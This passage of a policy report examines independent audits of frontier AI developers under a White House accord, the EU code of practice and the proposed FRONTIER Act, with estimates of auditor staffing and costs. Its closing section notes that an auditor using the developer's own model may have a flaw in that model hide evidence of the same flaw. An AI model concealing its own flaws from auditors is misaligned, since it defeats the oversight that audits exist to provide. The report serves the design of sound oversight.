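Large companies organise their financial audits in a similar way, and the structure would be an improvement at a developer where auditors now report only to management. The committee also has to make sure that the company fixes the problems the auditors find. But the committee answers to the company's owners, and the accord doesn't require anyone to show the report to the government or the public.

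The accord creates no legal duties. Mascellino reports that Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." But the signatories accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. They agreed to form the internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. They are to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have the board committee meet by then, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report.

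The order of these dates is a problem because the companies have to hire auditors a month before the standards for their controls are due. A signed contract would meet the December deadline and, as Stan points out, there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. In the December statement, the auditor's job is to "monitor model safety", which could mean auditing controls, regularly testing models or simply reading the internal team's reports.

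Desai argues that the accord leaves a critical gap because it does not define who is qualified to do the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Her company sells such assessments and would gain from the minimum qualifications she proposes, but she describes the gap accurately. Under the accord, Larkfield could hire a firm that had helped design its controls, and the two could agree to leave the engineers' internal model out of the scope.

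Even a strict accord would cover only its signatories. Microsoft and Amazon, which also train large models, are not among the six.

### What Europe asks of evaluators

Unlike the American audits, the EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, calls for outsiders to test models. In addition to running its own tests, a signatory must have independent external evaluators test a model for each systemic risk, such as help with biological weapons or loss of control. The evaluators must have expertise in the risk and experience of testing models, keep information secure, and agree to protect commercial secrets.

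The code lets a developer skip the outside tests in two cases. The first is when the model is at least as safe, on the risk in question, as a comparable model that has already gone through the process. The second is when the developer has looked for qualified evaluators early enough and found none, for example after a public call open for 20 business days. In the second case, the developer must take the extra uncertainty into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

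The exception for a failed search is realistic in a small market, but a developer could exploit it. If Larkfield offered little money and only a week of access, few good evaluators would respond. Illinois has no such exception, so a developer there has to find a competent auditor or break the law. If developers had to publish the terms of the call and the reasons for each refusal, it would be easier to see whether Larkfield had really tried.

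Under the code, signatories are also to give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models, including the models' written reasoning and the versions with the fewest safeguards. They promise not to retaliate against evaluators who test in good faith, which is close to the "safe harbour" that researchers have sought since 2024. The exception for comparably safe models applies here too.

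Signing the code is voluntary. In 2025 Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains these commitments. But the AI Act itself binds every developer that offers a model with systemic risk in the EU, so a company that hasn't signed has to show in some other way that it has assessed the risks adequately.

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers that breach these duties. It can demand documents and access to a model, and it can appoint independent experts to evaluate the model on its behalf. No American instrument in the table provides for outside experts who work for the authority instead of the developer. The Commission can appoint them when it suspects a systemic risk or when a developer's information is insufficient, so developers will still appoint the evaluators for most tests.

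### What private auditors have received, and under what control

Lawmakers have so far given private auditors mainly compliance audits, which suit them best. Stein and colleagues would also leave benchmarks and most security audits to a supervised market, but the American instruments require neither. Audits in Illinois cover security only as far as the developer's own framework does, and no instrument in the table requires a developer to let testers try to steal its model weights. Europe asks private evaluators to test models, including for risks that Stein and colleagues would assign to a public body or an auditor appointed by one.

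The FRONTIER Act departs furthest from their proposal. It would have developers choose the IVO that judges whether their safeguards are adequate, even though a second reviewer can rarely show that such a judgement was too lenient. An IVO risks losing its licence, but only if the authority finds out that it did something wrong.

| Control | Where it exists |
|---|---|
| Licence or registration | FRONTIER Act for IVOs; California registry |
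| Ban on payment by result | Illinois |
| Auditor assigned by a public authority | Nowhere as a rule; the European Commission can appoint experts for its own evaluations |
| Auditors paid from a pooled fund | Nowhere; Illinois charges developers only for the state's own administrative costs |
| Full report goes to the authority | Not guaranteed anywhere |
| Routine second audit or inspection of the auditor's files | Nowhere yet; the FRONTIER Act's licensing rules could add it |
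| Sanctions on a bad auditor | FRONTIER Act, through the IVO's licence |
| Power to restrict a dangerous model | FRONTIER Act; the European Commission under the AI Act |

Illinois could fill two of these gaps without waiting for Congress. Its legislature could let state officials read the full audit report in a secure reading room, and could require auditors to keep working papers where an inspector could read them, on the developer's premises if necessary. The emergency management agency must recommend any changes to the law in a yearly report, but the first is not due until 1 January 2029, a year after the audits begin.

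## How many auditors would be needed, and who would pay?

A law that requires audits is of little use if there are too few competent auditors. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill, accounts for a possible shortage. It gives a very large developer at least a year to retain an IVO after the government first licenses one with room for a new client, so the duty never begins if no competent firm applies. Estimates of the staff required range from a few dozen people to several thousand, depending on the method.

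### Scaling from other industries

Stein and colleagues started from the regulators in the industries they compared. They counted the public employees who carry out or oversee audits, divided by the industry's yearly revenue, and multiplied by $25 billion, the revenue of the American generative AI industry in 2024. For aircraft, this gives

1,822 employees / $63 billion × $25 billion ≈ 720 employees,

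which they publish as a range of 600 to 900. The last column of the table applies the same method to an AI industry of $100 billion.

| Regime | Public audit staff | Industry revenue | Scaled to $25 billion | Scaled to $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear cybersecurity | 36 | $0.36 billion | 1,250–2,000 | 5,000–8,000 |
| Aircraft | 1,822 | $63 billion | 600–900 | 2,400–3,600 |
| Power grid cybersecurity | 11 | $0.81 billion | 250–400 | 1,000–1,600 |
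| Medical devices | 1,207 | $185 billion | 100–200 | 400–800 |
| Company accounts | 2 | $145 billion | Under 30 | Under 120 |

Stein and colleagues base their estimate of hundreds of public auditors on these figures, assuming that AI remains a critical and concentrated industry.

The last column shows the method's main weakness. If six developers quadruple their revenue, the estimated number of auditors needed also quadruples, even if the companies release no more models than before. Stein and colleagues acknowledge that the size of the industry need not match the demand for audits.

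The scaled figures also depend on which revenue is used. Nuclear cybersecurity has the highest figure, although only 36 people do the work, because Stein and colleagues divided by sales of cybersecurity for nuclear plants rather than the much larger sales of electricity. The ratio in the appendix also seems to be wrong. It is given as 66.67 employees per billion dollars, but 36 employees divided by $0.36 billion is 100 per billion, which would scale to 2,500 employees, above the published range.

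Another reason the figure for company accounts is too low is that it covers two employees of the Securities and Exchange Commission who deal with the accounting board's appointments and budget, but not the board's own staff, who inspect the audit firms. The think tank IFP estimates that a technical expert in the US government costs about $350,000 a year in total. At that rate, the board's 2026 budget of $362 million would pay for roughly 1,000 people. Scaled to a $25 billion AI industry, that is about 180 people. Overseeing private auditors can therefore take a large staff too.

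### Counting the work

An estimate based on the audits themselves depends on the number of models instead of revenue. The inputs below are assumptions. The team size follows Stein and colleagues, who think auditing for a single threat could take up to a dozen auditors.

- There are six developers.
- Each releases four major models a year.
- Auditors test each model for five threats, such as help with biological weapons.
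- Each threat takes twelve auditors a month.

6 × 4 × 5 × 12 = 1,440 person-months = 120 person-years

Doubling any input doubles the total, so the most important input is the one with the widest plausible range.

| Input | Assumption | Plausible range | Person-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 6 | 4 to 10 | 80 to 200 |
| Major models per developer each year | 4 | 2 to 12 | 60 to 360 |
| Auditors per model, for one month | 60 (12 for each of five threats) | 10 to 100 | 20 to 200 |

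The range for auditors per model comes from the specialists whom Stein and colleagues consulted in 2024. They expected expert adversarial testing to take 10 to 100 people for a month per model within one to three years, if the risks proved critical. They gave the same range for tests of a model's hidden abilities, its interactions with people and its effects on society. If each of the four kinds of test needed its own team, the total would be 80 to 800 person-years.

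The number of models is the next most important input, and it depends on what counts as a major model. If auditors also have to test large updates and models that only the developer's staff use, four a year is too low.

Governance and security audits add much less work. At the upper end of the specialists' estimates, a governance audit takes 38 person-weeks and a security audit takes nine person-months. Giving each developer one of each every year would add about 9 person-years. Repeating the governance audit for each of the 24 models would raise that to 22 person-years.

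These security audits use a small team of testers. In RAND's scale of attackers, an ordinary operation by a leading state involves about 100 people for a year, so realistically simulating one against a single developer would take nearly as much labour as all the model tests.

Stein and colleagues would leave some audits to private firms. Excluding benchmarks, which need few people, these audits make up only about 7 to 15 per cent of the labour in this count. Most of the labour goes into tests that they want public bodies to take part in.

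The count leaves out the time auditors need to design tests, which can be considerable. IFP's estimate of what the American testing centre would need to do all the work the administration has given it includes $24.6 million a year for developing evaluations and standards, but only $13.7 million for monitoring AI and running the evaluations. The $13.7 million would pay for about 39 people, a third of the 120 above, so IFP must have much smaller teams in mind. It also expects a finished set of tests to last for many years. That looks optimistic, because leading models have already solved nearly all the problems in several hard benchmarks.

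Releases also don't arrive evenly. Auditing two models a month takes 120 people, but four in the same month would take 240. Stein and colleagues suggest that the public body keep a pool of accredited outside experts it can appoint quickly.

### Who is available

The American centre had about $15 million for the 2026 financial year, according to IFP. Congress provided $10 million, and the rest was half of a two-year loan from a government technology fund. The table shows how many people different budgets could employ at $350,000 per person. Actual staff numbers would be lower because a testing body also has to pay for computing and outside contracts.

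| Budget | Yearly amount | People it could pay for |
|---|---|---|
| American centre, 2026 | $15 million | 43 |
| American centre, White House request for 2027 | $27 million | 77 |
| American centre, IFP's minimal version | $26 million | 74 |
| American centre, IFP's full version | $84 million | 240 |
| British institute, at eight times the American centre's $10 million from Congress | About $80 million | 229 |

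The White House request would therefore pay for little more than IFP's minimal version. IFP notes that officials prepared the request before the release of Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5, two models that were much better at cyberattacks.

Politicians of both parties have said they want a larger centre. The White House science director, Michael Kratsios, told Congress in January that the centre could "certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026). In June a House committee advanced a bill to put the centre into law and authorise funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The broader draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act went further, listing $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029 along with fees from IVOs and large developers, according to the Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence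 Act*. But an authorisation only permits spending, and Congress has to provide the money separately.

Among private bodies, METR has too few people to test every major release. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which Miles Brundage launched in January 2026, works on auditing standards and policy but doesn't carry out audits. Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, reports that AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted to fund 14 staff for two years. The full $13 million works out at about $464,000 per person per year, so IFP's figure of $350,000 may be too low for this field.

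The big accounting firms are much larger, and the 9 to 22 person-years of governance and security audits would be a small part of one firm's work. The difficulty is finding people with the right combination of skills. The next table shows average salaries that Stein and colleagues collected in 2024.

| Type of audit | Main skill | Typical salary | Who is scarce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | Compliance auditing | $85,000–95,000 | Auditors who know enough about AI to challenge an engineer's answer |
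| Security | Cybersecurity | $120,000–123,000 | People with clearances who know how states attack |
| Benchmarks | Machine-learning engineering | $150,000–182,000 | Engineers who will turn down a developer's offer |
| Adversarial tests | Machine learning and knowledge of the danger | At least as much as for benchmarks | People who can draw out an ability and judge whether it is dangerous |
| Effects on people and society | Social science | No figure | Researchers who can also analyse large amounts of usage data |

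Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team, because otherwise nobody can audit that role's work. Few firms could meet this standard alone. Brundage suggests combining people from an audit firm, a security testing firm, an AI safety non-profit and a university.

The White House accord may worsen the shortage at first, because the six companies have to staff their internal safety teams and hire auditors by the same deadline. They will probably recruit from the same small group of experts as the auditors, and can usually pay more. A public body has an even harder time recruiting. IFP uses $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington, as the midpoint of pay for technical staff, and says that senior researchers will cost more. The June draft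 would have let the centre pay critical experts above that scale, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions, Great American AI Act*.

### Who would pay

At $350,000 each, 120 person-years of model tests cost $42 million a year. A levy split equally among six developers would charge each $7 million, or about 0.23 per cent of Larkfield's $3 billion revenue. The $42 million total is small for the industry but nearly three times the American centre's 2026 budget, so who pays has a large effect on how many auditors there are.

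Stein and colleagues recommend a mix of public money and industry fees. Public budgets can pay for tests that no company wants, but they adjust slowly. A levy can grow with the number of models if the law allows it. The registration fee in the FRONTIER Act would be too narrow for this purpose because it is limited to the cost of running the register of developers.

The supply of auditors can grow fastest when developers pay them directly, but this gives auditors a reason to be lenient. Anthropic and Accenture's planned investment in embedded evaluation and related work comes to at least $400 million a year, about 27 times the American centre's budget. Philanthropy lets a body like AVERI start without depending on developers, but the $7.5 million AVERI had raised by January would support its planned staff for little more than a year.

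Insurers could create demand for audits without a new law. According to Kahn, they might require an audit of a model before insuring businesses against its failure or before insuring its developer. Investors and large customers might also insist on audits. AIUC, the insurer behind the AIUC-1 standard, has donated to AVERI.

An insurer loses money when an auditor overlooks a problem, so it has a reason to prefer strict auditors, but it loses no more than the policy's limit. Suppose Larkfield has a policy that pays up to $500 million. If an audit cuts the yearly chance of a loss of that size from 2 to 1 per cent, it saves the insurer $5 million a year on average. Another audit might cut the yearly chance of a $5 trillion disaster by 0.01 percentage points, which would save society $500 million a year on average but the insurer only $50,000. Insurers will therefore pay for audits of everyday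 failures more readily than for tests of catastrophic risks.

The FRONTIER Act would also shield IVOs from most lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they assessed. Victims could sue only over death or serious injury, and would have to prove willful misconduct. This would help small firms enter the market, because they would not need insurance against a ruinous claim. But liability insurers would also have little reason to check how well an IVO works.

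### A market with six clients

Six developers can support only a few specialist auditors. A firm with twelve people working on each of the five threats has 60 employees and costs $21 million a year. The $42 million of model tests would provide enough work for two such firms. If each firm had three clients of equal size, losing one would cut its income by a third.

Narrower firms would need less money to start. A team of twelve that tests for one threat costs $4.2 million a year, so the same work could support ten teams, two for each threat. Stein and colleagues advise auditors to concentrate on one or two subfields. But a lead auditor would have to combine the teams' results, and a developer that disliked one team would still have only one alternative for that threat.

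If government employees ran all these tests, private firms would be left mainly with governance and security audits, worth about $3 million to $8 million a year at the same cost per person. A large accounting firm could do that work alongside its other business, but there would not be enough of it to support several specialist firms. A public body can avoid this by appointing private teams to run some critical tests, and the developer would still not choose its auditor.

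The FRONTIER Act would make demand steadier. An IVO would have to report on its client at least every six months, and the Under Secretary could order extra assessments at any time, for example to check earlier findings. But each IVO would first have to show that it is independent of the AI industry. That may be difficult for a specialist whose only possible clients are six AI developers, unless the rules treat audit fees differently from other income.

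### Can AI tools reduce the labour?

The specialists gave their estimates in early 2024, and AI tools have improved greatly since then. These tools can now write much of the software that runs a test, and search logs for missing approvals. They can also help evaluators read a model's written reasoning. IFP notes that evaluators have to go through hundreds of pages of it to learn whether the model failed because of a faulty question.

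Suppose these tasks take up 60 per cent of an auditor's time and tools cut that time by three quarters. This saves 0.6 × 0.75 = 45 per cent of the total work, reducing it from 120 person-years to 66. If developers also use AI to work faster and release eight major models a year instead of four, the total rises to 132 person-years, more than the original 120.

Some of the work is hard to automate, such as interviewing staff, inspecting buildings and recruiting volunteers for studies of what people can do with a model. Someone also has to take responsibility for the conclusion. Even the best models fell short of Epoch AI's standard for its own staff, so auditors still have to check what their tools produce.

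The choice of tool can also compromise an audit. If the auditor uses Larkfield's model to read Larkfield's test results, a flaw in the model may cause it to miss evidence of that same flaw. If she uses a rival's model through its ordinary service, she sends Larkfield's secrets to the rival's servers. She can avoid both problems by running another developer's open model on her own computers, although that model may miss things that a stronger one would catch.
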